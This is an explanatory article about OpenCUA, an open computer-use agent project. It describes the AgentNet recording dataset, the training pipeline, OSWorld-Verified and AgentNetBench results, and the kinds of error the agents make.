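# OpenCUA: open computer-use agent models and the AgentNet dataset

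## Computer-use agents and what OpenCUA released

OpenCUA is an open-source framework for building computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it in August 2025 with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and co-authors from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) presents a program for recording people at work on their computers, a dataset of these recordings, a method for turning them into training material, and a family of trained models that anyone may download.

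The models are vision-language models, which are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text. To move the mouse, for example, a model writes a command, and an ordinary program executes it on a real or virtual machine.

### How the loop works

A run starts with an instruction in plain language. One of the project's demonstration tasks is to install the autoDocstring extension in the code editor VS Code. The surrounding program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instruction. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, perhaps a click at the screen coordinates of the Extensions icon. The program performs the click, takes a new screenshot and prompts the model again. The model might then type the extension's name into a search box and, in a later step, click "Install". This continues until the model issues an action that ends the task or reaches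 its step limit.

The paper's notation for this is compact. Let $I$ be the instruction, $s_i$ the state at step $i$ (in practice, a screenshot) and $a_i$ the action the agent takes there. At every step the model supplies a probability for each possible next action:

$$P(a_i \mid I, s_0, a_0, \dots, s_i)$$

This is the probability of an action, given the instruction, everything the agent has seen and done so far, and the current screen. A trajectory is the full record of a task. It contains the instruction and a series of state-action pairs, each made up of a screenshot and the action that followed.

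A person's recorded session has the same form, so developers can use it for supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to imitate given examples. Here, the training raises the probability that the model assigns to whatever the human did next.

The formula conditions on the whole history, but screenshots take up a lot of a model's input, so OpenCUA's agent by default sees only three, including the current one, plus a short text record of its earlier actions. The word "state" is also imprecise, because a screenshot shows only part of the true state, which is the entire machine, including its files and settings. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which OpenCUA's main results rest, treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the agent never sees the full state of the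 world. For example, a document with unsaved changes can look nearly identical to a saved one, and an agent that misses the difference will fail a task it seemed to have finished.

The agent can click (left, right, middle, double or triple), move the pointer, drag, scroll, type text, press a key or a combination such as Ctrl+C, wait, and terminate. It expresses most of these actions as calls to PyAutoGUI, a Python library that simulates mouse and keyboard input. The terminate action is important because the agent has to judge for itself when the work is done.

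To click, the model must turn a description such as "the Save button" into the correct screen coordinates, a skill researchers call grounding. Some other agents use the accessibility tree to help with this. The tree is a structured list of on-screen elements, with their names and positions, that the operating system provides mainly for screen readers. OpenCUA's agent uses only the screenshot.

OpenCUA models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning has three levels. L1 is just a description of the action ("click the Extensions icon"). L2 adds a thought before the action, where the model can reflect on its last step and plan the next one. L3 adds a description of the screen before the thought. The models train on all three levels and use L2 by default when they run.

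### OSWorld and its corrected version

OSWorld tests computer-use agents by giving them 369 tasks on virtual machines running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and checking what they did. The tasks use real applications: the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office programs, the Thunderbird mail client, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC and the code editor VS Code. Many tasks start partway through a piece of work, with a file already open or a window already resized, because people tend to want help at that point.

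Each task comes with a setup file and a checking script. When the agent stops, the script collects the relevant evidence from the machine and compares it with the required result. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's stored cookies to see whether any remain. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions. Some tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes these by recognising that they can't be done. In the original study, people completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model of early 2024 completed about 12%.

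The script checks only the machine's final state, so an agent loses nothing by reaching the right result in an unexpected way. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that in roughly another 30% a Python script can replace much of the clicking. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of skill with graphical programs than the benchmark's name suggests. Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks to have serious errors, which it calls a normal rate for AI benchmarks. Some checks are too lenient. For example, one task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but the script accepts any reduction, even one that makes the text unreadable.

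Scores also depend on the step budget, the maximum number of actions an agent may take on a task. The original OSWorld experiments allowed 15, and later results usually use budgets of 15, 50 or 100. It is not entirely clear how many actions a task needs. Wang and colleagues say most tasks take between 15 and 50, while an analysis cited by Epoch AI found that most could be done in fewer than ten. The second figure counts the shortest possible route, which may explain the difference, since agents take detours and repeat actions. Results also vary from run to run, so researchers sometimes report Pass@n, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *n* attempts.

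By 2025, some websites used in OSWorld had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors. Some instructions had also turned out to be ambiguous, and some scoring scripts rejected correct answers. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (28 July 2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months addressing some 300 reported problems, mostly by correcting the scripts rather than changing the tasks. All OSWorld scores for OpenCUA's main models come from the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to load, so the *OSWorld* website allows evaluations to use only the other 361.

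Before the repair, each developer ran OSWorld on its own machines, and some altered tasks in ways that raised their scores, which made published scores hard to compare. For the new verified leaderboard, the OSWorld team normally runs each submitted agent on Amazon's cloud servers and reports the result, though trusted institutions may send in records of their own runs instead.

That team is XLANG Lab, which also built OpenCUA. Ten of the OSWorld paper's seventeen authors also signed the OpenCUA paper. OpenCUA's first two authors, Xinyuan Wang and Bowen Wang, were among the four students who ran the 2025 re-evaluation, and XLANG Lab thanks Moonshot AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others for feedback and fixes. OpenCUA's scores are therefore not outside measurements, and its developers knew the test unusually well. This does not make the scores wrong. Competing models ran on the same platform, and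 the team publishes the trajectories for others to inspect. The lab also had to write much of the code that connected closed models such as Claude to the benchmark, so those models' scores depend partly on the quality of that code.

### What was missing in August 2025

When OpenCUA appeared, the strongest computer-use agents were closed. OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to theirs but kept critical details of how they had built them private. Wang and colleagues argue that independent researchers need open agents to study the limits and risks, because people will increasingly let such agents make consequential decisions for them.

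Safety researchers can set traps for a closed agent and report its attack success rate, the share of safety-test tasks in which the agent carries out the harmful outcome. But they can't retrain the agent or trace bad behavior back to the training examples that caused it. Open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, make retraining possible, but tracing behavior to its source requires the training data.

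Open research lacked several things needed to build a competitive agent. No available tool let non-technical people record their ordinary work across Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Public trajectory datasets were small and came mostly from phones and web pages, which allow a narrower range of actions than a desktop. Published accounts of training were not detailed enough for another group to repeat the work.

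In July 2025, XLANG Lab saw data as the bottleneck for computer-use agents. It credited the success of OpenCUA and of UI-TARS, a rival family of models from ByteDance, mainly to large amounts of recorded human computer use. In the same announcement, however, the highest scores belonged to agentic frameworks, which combine several models or tools in a fixed workflow, and some of these relied on general reasoning models without special training for computer use. General-purpose models have since moved far ahead. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, about twice the score of the best OpenCUA model. These results don't show whether data was the bottleneck, because nobody outside the companies that make these models knows how many recordings went into them.

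### The parts and who supplied them

The release covers the whole path from a person at a keyboard to a trained agent.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| AgentNetTool | Records screen video, mouse and keyboard input, and accessibility trees on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu |
| AgentNet | Holds about 22,600 human demonstrations |
| Data-processing code | Condenses raw input into actions, pairs each with a screenshot and adds written reasoning |
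| AgentNetBench | Compares a model's predicted actions with human ones on 100 tasks, without a live computer |
| OpenCUA models | Predict actions from screenshots; the main ones are OpenCUA-7B, OpenCUA-32B and, later, OpenCUA-72B |

The numbers in the model names are approximate sizes in billions of parameters. The team built all the models by fine-tuning existing vision-language models, most from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Moonshot AI.

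XLANG Lab led the project and, with its academic partners, produced the recording tool and the Windows and macOS part of the dataset. Moonshot AI supplied the computing infrastructure for training, the Ubuntu demonstrations, and general training data on subjects such as mathematics and instruction following, all of which a university group would struggle to pay for. The team mixed the general data with the computer-use examples.

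Because of this arrangement, the Qwen-based models use the text-encoding scheme of Moonshot's Kimi-VL and a simplified way of tracking the position of words and image patches, so standard software for loading Qwen models does not handle them correctly by default. More seriously, the training code ran on Moonshot's internal systems. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenCUA*, a February 2026 copy of the project's repository page, still lists the training code as a to-do item, with a version for open infrastructure in development. Other groups therefore have a detailed description of the training but must write the software themselves. Everything in the repository is under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

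### The order of events

OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-32B first appeared on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard with results dated 28 July 2025, the day the benchmark came out. Wang and colleagues posted the paper on 12 August, with OpenCUA-32B as its leading model. The code repository opened the next day, and the code for AgentNetTool followed on 4 September. Later that month NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper as a spotlight, a distinction it gives to a small share of submissions.

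The team released OpenCUA-72B on 3 October. They announced it as first on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, which was true only among single models that didn't use the accessibility tree and couldn't also act by running code. In Yutori's copy of the results, several agentic frameworks already had higher scores, as did AutoGLM-OS-9B, a single model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI that could also run code and had reached 48.0% in September.

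OpenCUA-72B, the largest model, was released after the paper first appeared, so the paper's main result differs between versions. Version 1 of the preprint, from August 2025, leads with OpenCUA-32B, which scored 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified. The current preprint and the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings lead with OpenCUA-72B, which scored 45.0%. The repository page names the 72B model as the best open one in its introduction, but names the 32B model further down.

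## From screen recordings to training examples

One demonstration illustrates how a recording from someone's own computer becomes a training example. The task was to open a Google Docs document called "Destination Columns-A", find the first word of its second paragraph, look that word up on Wikipedia and add the description as a footnote.

### Recording and review

The person making the recording, whom the project calls an annotator, installs AgentNetTool and OBS Studio, a free screen-recording program. When they press "Start Recording", the tool's window disappears and they carry out the task. The tool saves the screen video, input and accessibility tree, and uses a browser plug-in to save the HTML of the web pages they visit.

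Annotators sometimes have to pause for the recording tool, although Wang and colleagues say it records people without disrupting their work. In its official guide, *Annotation Pipeline*, XLANG Lab tells annotators not to click or type while the tool's icon is red, because the tool is then collecting data from the machine and the recording would be incomplete.

When the recording ends, the tool lists the annotator's actions with a short video clip for each. The annotator checks that the clips match the list and deletes any action the task doesn't need. Then they write a task description, which should be clear enough for another person to follow but should not spell out every click. The guide gives "Make some changes to the website" as an example that is too vague, and a request to play a song by "my favourite singer" as one that is too personal. The tool can polish the wording with AI, but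 the guide advises against it because the lab wanted natural descriptions.

Staff can't see any of this until the annotator uploads it. They then check each task by hand and label it rejected, ok, good or excellent, depending on how clear the goal is and how much variety and complexity the task adds. The project asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five.

### From raw input to state-action pairs

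A typical task produces thousands of low-level events, because the computer records every small pointer movement and every key press and release. This is too much detail for training, so Wang and colleagues use a set of fixed rules, which they call action reduction, to condense the events into the short list of actions the agent can take.

At one point in the footnote task, the annotator clicks a Google search box. Suppose they then typed "wiki". A simplified, invented log of those few seconds might look like this:

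| Raw events | After action reduction |
|---|---|
| 60 pointer movements from mid-screen to the search box, left button down, left button up | `click(x=0.157, y=0.123)` |
| W down, W up, I down, I up, K down, K up, I down, I up | `write("wiki")` |

The rules reduce these seventy events to two actions. The first action's coordinates are fractions of the screen's width and height, so the click lands 15.7% of the way across and 12.3% of the way down. Other rules merge consecutive scroll-wheel ticks into a single scroll, turn Ctrl and C into one hotkey action, and combine the parts of a drag or a double-click. In the finished data, clicks make up roughly 60% of actions and typing 8% to 10%.

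Each action also needs a screenshot of what the person saw before taking it. The video frame from the moment of the click is a poor choice because the pointer is already on the search box. A model trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the pointer is. It would do very well in training but fail in real use, where nobody has moved the pointer to the right place beforehand.

To avoid this, the code finds when the pointer started moving towards its target and searches backwards from there for the last visually distinct frame. In the invented log, this is a frame from before the first of the 60 movements, with the pointer still in the middle of the screen. Wang and colleagues call this step state-action matching. After the annotator's last action, the code adds one more screenshot and pairs it with the terminate action, which gives the model examples of when to stop.

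### What AgentNet contains

The resulting dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks. About 12,000 come from Windows, 5,000 from macOS and 5,000 from Ubuntu. The tasks average 18.6 steps and cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. For comparison, AndroidControl, a large dataset of phone tasks, has 15,283 tasks that average 5.5 steps, and Mind2Web, a well-known set of web tasks, has 2,350 that average 7.3.

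Example tasks on the project page from XLANG Lab (2025) include calculating average scores in Google Sheets, buying a Kindle book on Amazon, changing the fonts in PowerPoint's Slide Master and playing a particular song on Spotify. Since December 2025, anyone has been able to browse the trajectories in an online viewer.

Wang and colleagues say that the tasks often involve several applications, professional tools or uncommon features, though in their analysis GPT-4o classified only 30.6% of the tasks as using more than one application or website, 12.9% as needing professional knowledge, and 12.9% as using uncommon features. Nearly half of the data involves web applications. The number of applications is approximate, because programs have different names on different systems and the method for matching these names was at best 83% accurate.

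The recordings are also a little less natural than everyday computer use. Annotators chose their own tasks, but only for about 200 popular applications and websites, with a cap on the number of tasks per application, and they could take ideas from YouTube tutorials. They worked on real computers with their usual habits, but probably did many of the tasks only to record them. The team made sure that none of the tasks overlapped with OSWorld's, and drew the AgentNetBench tasks from the Windows and macOS part of the dataset.

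Over six months, 634 people contributed part-time. The numbers below are for uploads before final verification, so they add up to slightly more than the finished dataset.

| Source of annotators | People | Uploaded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal students | 38 | 4,943 |
| Students at other universities | 135 | 5,168 |
| Prolific, a crowd-work website | 294 | 1,218 |
| Four annotation companies | 167 | 12,766 |

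Prolific supplied almost half of the annotators but only 5% of the tasks. The recruitment notice, *AgentNet Annotation Tool*, offered £2 for a first task, including installation time, and another £1.50 if the work was good. It invited those who passed to go on to 100, 500 or more than 1,000 tasks. Prolific annotators uploaded about four tasks each, while the internal students averaged 130.

The Prolific annotators and those from one of the companies were native English speakers. The rest, who made about 86% of the uploads, were native Chinese speakers. All of them had to write their task descriptions in English and try to use English versions of the software.

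Annotation cost about $20,000. At the reported speed of ten tasks an hour, that is roughly $9 per hour of work, including any share the annotation companies kept. Generating the written reasoning cost about another $0.60 per task. Wang and colleagues estimate that the whole dataset cost about $32,000, or $1.40 per task.

### Consent and privacy

The recording tool captures everything on an annotator's screen, which will eventually include something private. Annotators first sign a consent form that lists what the tool collects and forbids them to record sensitive information. Recordings stay on their machine until they upload them, and they can review the video, actions and accessibility trees first. After the upload, staff check each task for private information, and GPT-4o later scans it again. The team rejects any task found to contain private information.

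GPT-4o rates each task's privacy risk as none, low, medium or high. It relies heavily on keywords, which leads to false alarms. For example, it may rate a task as high risk because a password field appeared on the screen, even though the annotator never typed in it. A human reviewer would normally rate the same task as "none". Human reviewers are more precise, but they are slower and don't always agree with one another.

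Missed private data matters more than false alarms because it ends up in a public dataset. The automated scan works from written records of each step, including descriptions of the screen, so it could miss a name or account number that is visible in a screenshot but absent from the description. Only the annotator and the human reviewer could then catch it. In VentureBeat's *OpenCUA's open source computer-use agents rival proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic*, Xinyuan Wang says that the layered process provides "enterprise-grade robustness" for sensitive customer or financial data, but this is hard to assess because the paper gives no error rates for any of the checks.

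Asking for consent also shapes the data. People who read about the risks and decide not to take part are missing from AgentNet, and they may well use their computers differently from those who agree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias and accept it in order to collect data responsibly. They also list as a limitation that annotators don't always know the best way to do a task. If an annotator clicks through five menus instead of using a keyboard shortcut, the model learns the slower method.

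### Why the actions were not enough

At this stage each recording is a task description followed by screenshots and actions, which is all that supervised fine-tuning strictly needs. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 27,000 such trajectories, more than the released dataset contains because Moonshot AI kept some of its Ubuntu recordings private. The model solved 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, and adding more recordings of the same kind brought only limited gains.

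The footnote task suggests why. By the fifth step, the annotator has opened the document, selected and copied the word "Travelers", and switched to a browser tab that still shows results for an old search for "gpt". They then click the search box. The training example contains the instruction and the click, but not the reason for the click, which is that the annotator is looking up a word and needs to replace the old query. A model can learn from many such examples that people click search boxes, but little about when to click one.

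The team used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the missing reasoning for every step, with the model serving as generator, reflector and summarizer.

The generator writes the reasoning from the task goal, the screenshots, the actions so far, comments on the earlier steps, and the code of the action the annotator took. It produces a description of the screen, a thought that leads up to the action, and a plain-language description of the action. A bare pair of coordinates is hard for a model to interpret, so the team draws a red marker on the screenshot where the annotator clicked and adds a zoomed-in image of the area around it. Only the generator sees the marker, because in a training screenshot it would reveal where to click, as a hovering pointer would.

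The reflector checks the step by comparing the screenshots from before and after the action. It also examines the action code and the generator's text, in particular whether the description of the action matches the code and the screen. If the step was correct, the reflector explains what the step changed. If the step was wrong or unnecessary, the reflector explains why, and training skips it.

The summarizer works on the whole task. It rewrites vague goals to match what the annotator did, and scores each trajectory for fit with the goal, efficiency and difficulty. The lab had discouraged annotators from polishing their descriptions with AI, but a model later rewrote many of them.

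### Learning from mistakes

Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless demonstrations. A model trained only on these gets no examples of recovering from errors, even though it will make many. OpenCUA's pipeline keeps some of the annotators' mistakes so that the model can learn to recover from its own.

Suppose an annotator clicks the wrong browser tab and then goes back to the right one. The reflector marks the first click as a mistake, and training skips that step so the model does not learn to imitate it. The reflector's explanation still goes to the generator, which can begin the reasoning for the next step by stating that the last click opened the wrong page. The second click was correct, so it becomes a training example, from which the model learns to notice and correct such mistakes.

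The annotator guide's instruction to delete any action the task didn't need works against this to some extent, because it covers wrong clicks that are then undone. The pipeline can only use the mistakes that annotators overlooked or left in. The pipeline also depends on Claude's judgment, since the model is trained to imitate any wrong step that the reflector accepts.

### Three levels of reasoning

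From the generator's output, the team builds training examples in the formats L1, L2 and L3, all ending in the same action code. For the fifth step of the footnote task, they look roughly like this (the wording here is shortened):

| Level | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| L1: action | Click the Google search box that contains "gpt". |
| L2: thought and action | The browser has switched to the search page. I have copied "Travelers" and now need to look it up, but the box still holds an old query, so I should click it and replace the text. Then the L1 text. |
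| L3: observation, thought and action | A Google results page for "gpt" is open, and another tab holds the document. Then the L2 text. |

The full L2 thought is much longer and covers each finished part of the task, what remains, and what the screen is expected to show after the click. In every format, the history of earlier steps contains only the short L1 descriptions, and the training loss covers only the model's output for the current step.

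The generator is given the next action and writes a plausible reason for it. Nobody asked the annotators what they were thinking, and they could have had a different reason for the same click. In the footnote task, the generated thought is to type "Travelers Wikipedia" into the search box, but the annotator had copied the word two steps earlier, presumably to paste it.

OpenCUA models learn from reasoning that a different model wrote to fit actions a person had already chosen. This may not matter much for training, because a sensible reason can be useful even if it wasn't the person's real one. It matters more to anyone who reads an OpenCUA model's reasoning to find out why it did something. That reasoning may still guide what the model does, but the training data doesn't guarantee it.

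### How much the reflective reasoning helped

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of reflective reasoning by training two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B on 14,000 trajectories from Windows and macOS and 3,000 from Ubuntu. One version used the full reflective reasoning, and the other used the shorter reasoning from Aguvis, an earlier open agent whose method OpenCUA extends. The reflective version solved 15.3% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 11.5% for the version with shorter reasoning.

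The difference of 3.8 points is about 14 of the 369 tasks, and the paper gives a single score for each version. Three runs of the finished OpenCUA-7B with a budget of 15 steps ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. The difference is larger than this spread, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Both versions in the ablation had some reasoning, so comparing them doesn't show how much reasoning itself helps. The model with short reasoning scored more than twice the 4.4% result, with 10,000 fewer training trajectories. If the two experiments are otherwise comparable, which the paper doesn't establish, most of the benefit comes from having any written reasoning, and reflective reasoning adds a smaller amount.

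Wang and colleagues suspect that reflective reasoning helps because it makes the model better at correcting its own mistakes. This is plausible given how they built the data, but they measured only how many tasks each version completed, not how often it corrected itself.

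## Training the models and measuring them

Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2-VL-7B with one, three or five screenshots at a time, and chose three for the OpenCUA models. Three worked much better than one, because an agent that relies on images needs to compare them to see what its last action changed. Five were barely better than three, added about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments and image patches a model processes) and slowed learning. Replacing the short L1 history with the longer L2 thoughts did not help, possibly because false statements in old thoughts distracted the model.

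### Joint and staged training

The models are trained on three kinds of data. Planning data consists of the trajectories with their written reasoning. Grounding data pairs descriptions of on-screen elements with their positions, including 189,000 examples the team extracted from recorded accessibility trees. General data, from Moonshot AI, is unrelated to computer use, but a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained without the general text did slightly worse on OSWorld.

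The team trained OpenCUA-7B on 200 billion tokens, of which 20% were planning data, 20% grounding and 60% general. They mixed all three from the start because they wanted an all-round vision-language model that could also use a computer. Training took eight days on 128 Nvidia A100 processors.

OpenCUA-32B is more specialised and was trained in two stages. It first learned grounding and general skills from 35 billion tokens, then trained on another 60 billion, of which 45% were planning data, 20% grounding data and the rest general data.

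Both models were trained on about 18,000 trajectories from Windows and macOS and 20,000 from Ubuntu. Only 5,000 of the Ubuntu trajectories are public, so a group repeating the training with the released data would have a little over half as many trajectories.

Wang and colleagues say staged training works better when there is enough data and computing power, but they did not try both methods on the same base model. The 32B model's higher scores could therefore come from its size, the staged training or both. They probably don't come from more training on demonstrations, because by the percentages above, the 7B model processed about 40 billion tokens of planning data and the 32B model about 27 billion in its second stage.

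OpenCUA-72B also trained in two stages, with a much longer first stage of 250 billion tokens. Its training data included 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 model produced on Ubuntu with help from a grounding model called Jedi. The best OpenCUA model therefore learned partly from a closed model, and its size may not be the only reason it beats the 32B version.

### Which reasoning level works best

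For many of its experiments the team used a cheaper model, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, which it made by training an older base model on 28,000 trajectories. When trained on a mixture of L1, L2 and L3 examples, this model solved 18.5% of OSWorld's tasks. A version trained only on L2 solved 13.1%, or about 20 fewer tasks, although L2 is the format the models use when they run. Wang and colleagues had expected a mixture to help because the model learns something different from each level.

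Wang and colleagues also asked the mixture-trained model to write at each level during the test. It scored 16.9% with L1, 18.5% with L2 and 17.6% with L3. Earlier projects had found that L1 beat L2, and they think their result differs because their L2 thoughts are better. They suspect that L3 does worse than L2 because its screen descriptions mention many irrelevant elements. These scores are weak evidence for any ranking of the three levels, because L1 and L2 are only about six tasks apart and repeated runs of the same model can differ by more than that.

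### Results on OSWorld-Verified

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at each step budget, using results XLANG Lab published on the project page. The 7B and 32B scores, and the 72B score at 100 steps, are averages of three runs.

| Model | Open weights | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | Yes | 24.3 | 28.1 | 26.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | Yes | 29.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
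| OpenCUA-72B | Yes | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Yes | 24.5 | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenAI CUA | No | 26.0 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.5 |

The training clearly worked. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model that became OpenCUA-32B, solved only 3.9% of the tasks beforehand.

On this benchmark, OpenCUA-32B led the open models and beat OpenAI's agent, as Wang and colleagues claimed in August 2025. It scored more than seven points higher at 100 steps than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the other open models in the table. It beat OpenAI's agent by 3.4 points, or about 12 tasks, and even the worst of its three runs scored higher than that agent at every step budget.

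OpenCUA beat OpenAI's agent, which was based on GPT-4o, but still trailed the best closed models. Both Claude models in the table scored higher than OpenCUA-32B with 50 or 100 steps. OpenCUA-72B passed Claude 4 Sonnet in October, but by then Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues' claim that their smallest model, OpenCUA-7B, is the best open agent of its size is harder to defend. They cite a score of 27.3%, which is the best of its three runs at 100 steps. Its average is slightly below the score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which they include on the project page but not in the current paper's main table. The two models' scores are close at every step limit.

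Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 steps barely helped any of these agents. At the larger budget, OpenCUA-32B's successful runs took 11.6 steps on average and its failed runs took 30.6, so the extra steps mostly go to runs that fail anyway. OpenCUA-7B and Claude 4 Sonnet scored lower with 100 steps than with 50. One possible reason is that an agent that doesn't notice it has finished may keep clicking and undo its own work.

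### Scoring one step at a time

Running OSWorld takes many virtual machines and produces only a pass or fail for each task. AgentNetBench is a faster alternative. It takes 100 tasks from the human recordings, 61 on Windows and 39 on macOS, and asks the model for the next action at each step. A wrong answer doesn't affect later steps, because each step starts from what the human did.

The rules for a match depend on the action. A click must land inside a box around the target. Typed text must be close enough to the expected text, measured by the number of characters that would need changing. Keyboard shortcuts must match exactly. A scroll must start in the right area and go in the right direction. The model must issue the terminate action at exactly the right step. Since there is often more than one sensible next action, the team added acceptable alternatives by hand.

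| Model | Mouse actions | Typing and keys | Stopping | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 81.9% | 66.1% | 55.7% | 79.1% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 79.0% | 62.0% | 44.3% | 75.2% |
| OpenAI CUA | 71.7% | 57.3% | 80.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.2% | 52.6% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

OpenCUA has an advantage here because it trained on other tasks from the same dataset, with the same set of actions. OpenAI's agent did not have this training but was still much better at stopping when it should.

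Getting 79.1% of steps right is less impressive than it may sound. The benchmark's tasks average about 17.6 steps. If every step had an independent 79.1% chance of success and no mistake could be repaired, the model would complete very few of them:

$$0.791^{17.6} \approx 0.016$$

That is 1.6% of tasks. OpenCUA-32B does far better on OSWorld, partly because many tasks there are shorter and a live agent can correct itself. AgentNetBench may also reject some good actions that nobody listed. Still, small differences per step can become large differences per task. Before OpenCUA training, Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose 64.8% of steps correctly but completed hardly any OSWorld tasks.

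On OSWorld-G, which tests grounding (finding things on the screen) with 564 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5% and OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B scored 45.7%. But on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B solved 23.1% of the tasks, about six times as many as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so grounding was not Qwen2.5-VL-32B's main problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent needs good grounding, but that planning and reflection make the difference in whole tasks.

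### Does more data help?

Wang and colleagues argue that more recordings make a better agent, even when they come from a different operating system. Their main example is a rise from 9.8% to 18.5% on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, after they added recordings from Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. Because some of the added recordings were from Ubuntu, the rise alone doesn't show whether the Windows and macOS ones helped.

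They also trained a model on 7,000 Ubuntu and 14,000 Windows and macOS trajectories, which would separate the two effects, but their text gives no score for it. The test of reflective reasoning offers a substitute, because it used the same base model with a different mix of recordings:

| Ubuntu trajectories | Windows and macOS trajectories | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | None | 9.8% |
| 3,000 | 14,000 | 15.3% |
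| 10,000 | 17,000 | 18.5% |

The model with 3,000 Ubuntu trajectories did much better than the 9.8% model, which had more than twice as many. Unless the training runs differed in some other important way, the Windows and macOS recordings must have helped. It is unclear how much the additional Ubuntu recordings contributed to the 18.5% result.

In another set of experiments, the team trained each model on recordings from only one of these sources, then tested it on OSWorld, AgentNetBench and WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 tasks on live Windows machines. Average performance improved by 72% when the training data grew from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu trajectories, and by 125% when it grew from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS trajectories. Both gains equal roughly 40% for each doubling of the data. Models did best on the kind of system they had trained on, but they improved on the others too.

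The paper's conclusion calls these results "clear data scaling laws", which is a strong term for curves with only three data sizes each. The curves don't show how long the improvement would continue.

### Repeated attempts

An agent's results vary between attempts, which a single score doesn't show. OpenCUA-32B solves 34.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks on an average attempt with 100 steps, but solves 45.1% at least once in three attempts. For OpenCUA-72B, the corresponding figures are 45.0% and 53.0%.

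Wang and colleagues ran OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B 16 times with a budget of 50 steps. They set its temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to zero. At this setting a model always picks the most probable output, so identical screens should lead to identical actions. Even so, Pass@16 was 38.6%, compared with 20.1% for Pass@1.

The starting conditions were nearly the same each time, apart from details such as the system date. Slow network connections and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, can also change what the agent sees. One small change can lead it to take different steps. For example, when asked to reopen a closed browser tab, the agent sometimes presses Ctrl+Shift+T, which takes one step, and sometimes searches through the history menu, where it has more chances to make a mistake. In other tasks it does everything right except click "Save".

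Wang and colleagues see the gap between the agent's success rate with one attempt and with many as room for improvement, since further training or a way of choosing the best attempt might turn occasional successes into regular ones. For someone using the agent today, the gap is a reliability problem. Sixteen attempts help only if something can recognise the successful one, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have deleted a file or sent an email.

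### How the agents fail

Wang and colleagues inspected failed runs and describe six types of error, though they don't say how common each is. One is not knowing the program. For example, the agent fails when a task calls for the spreadsheet function VLOOKUP because it doesn't know the function. When asked to fill every blank cell with the value above it, the agent edits the cells one by one.

The agent also lacks precision. To turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript, it has to select a single character by dragging the mouse, but it often selects the neighboring letters too.

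The other four are more about keeping track of the work. If a click has no effect, the agent may repeat it indefinitely. It may stop too early or carry on after it has finished. It struggles with tasks that need more than 30 to 50 actions, such as sorting the files on a desktop into folders by their content. It also misses its own mistakes. For example, it may insert text one character away from the right place and judge the edit correct.

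A later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026), examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks for web and desktop agents. Planning errors and failures to check results were more common than errors in carrying out an action. Qian also found that 15.3% of the failures should not have counted against the agent, either because the scoring was wrong or because the task was broken.

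OpenCUA's agents can recover from some mistakes. In one run that Wang and colleagues document, the agent was asked to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It opened Chrome's extensions page in three steps. It should then have switched on "Developer mode", which reveals a button for loading local extensions, but it followed a link to the Chrome Web Store and clicked "Sign In".

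When Google's login page appeared, the agent wrote that it might not need an account to install a local file, and went back. It then reopened the menu, returned to the extensions page, switched on "Developer mode" and found the folder. The detour took six actions, a large share of a 15-step limit. Wang and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, so it shows that the agent can recover but not how often it does.

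### Where the scores stand now

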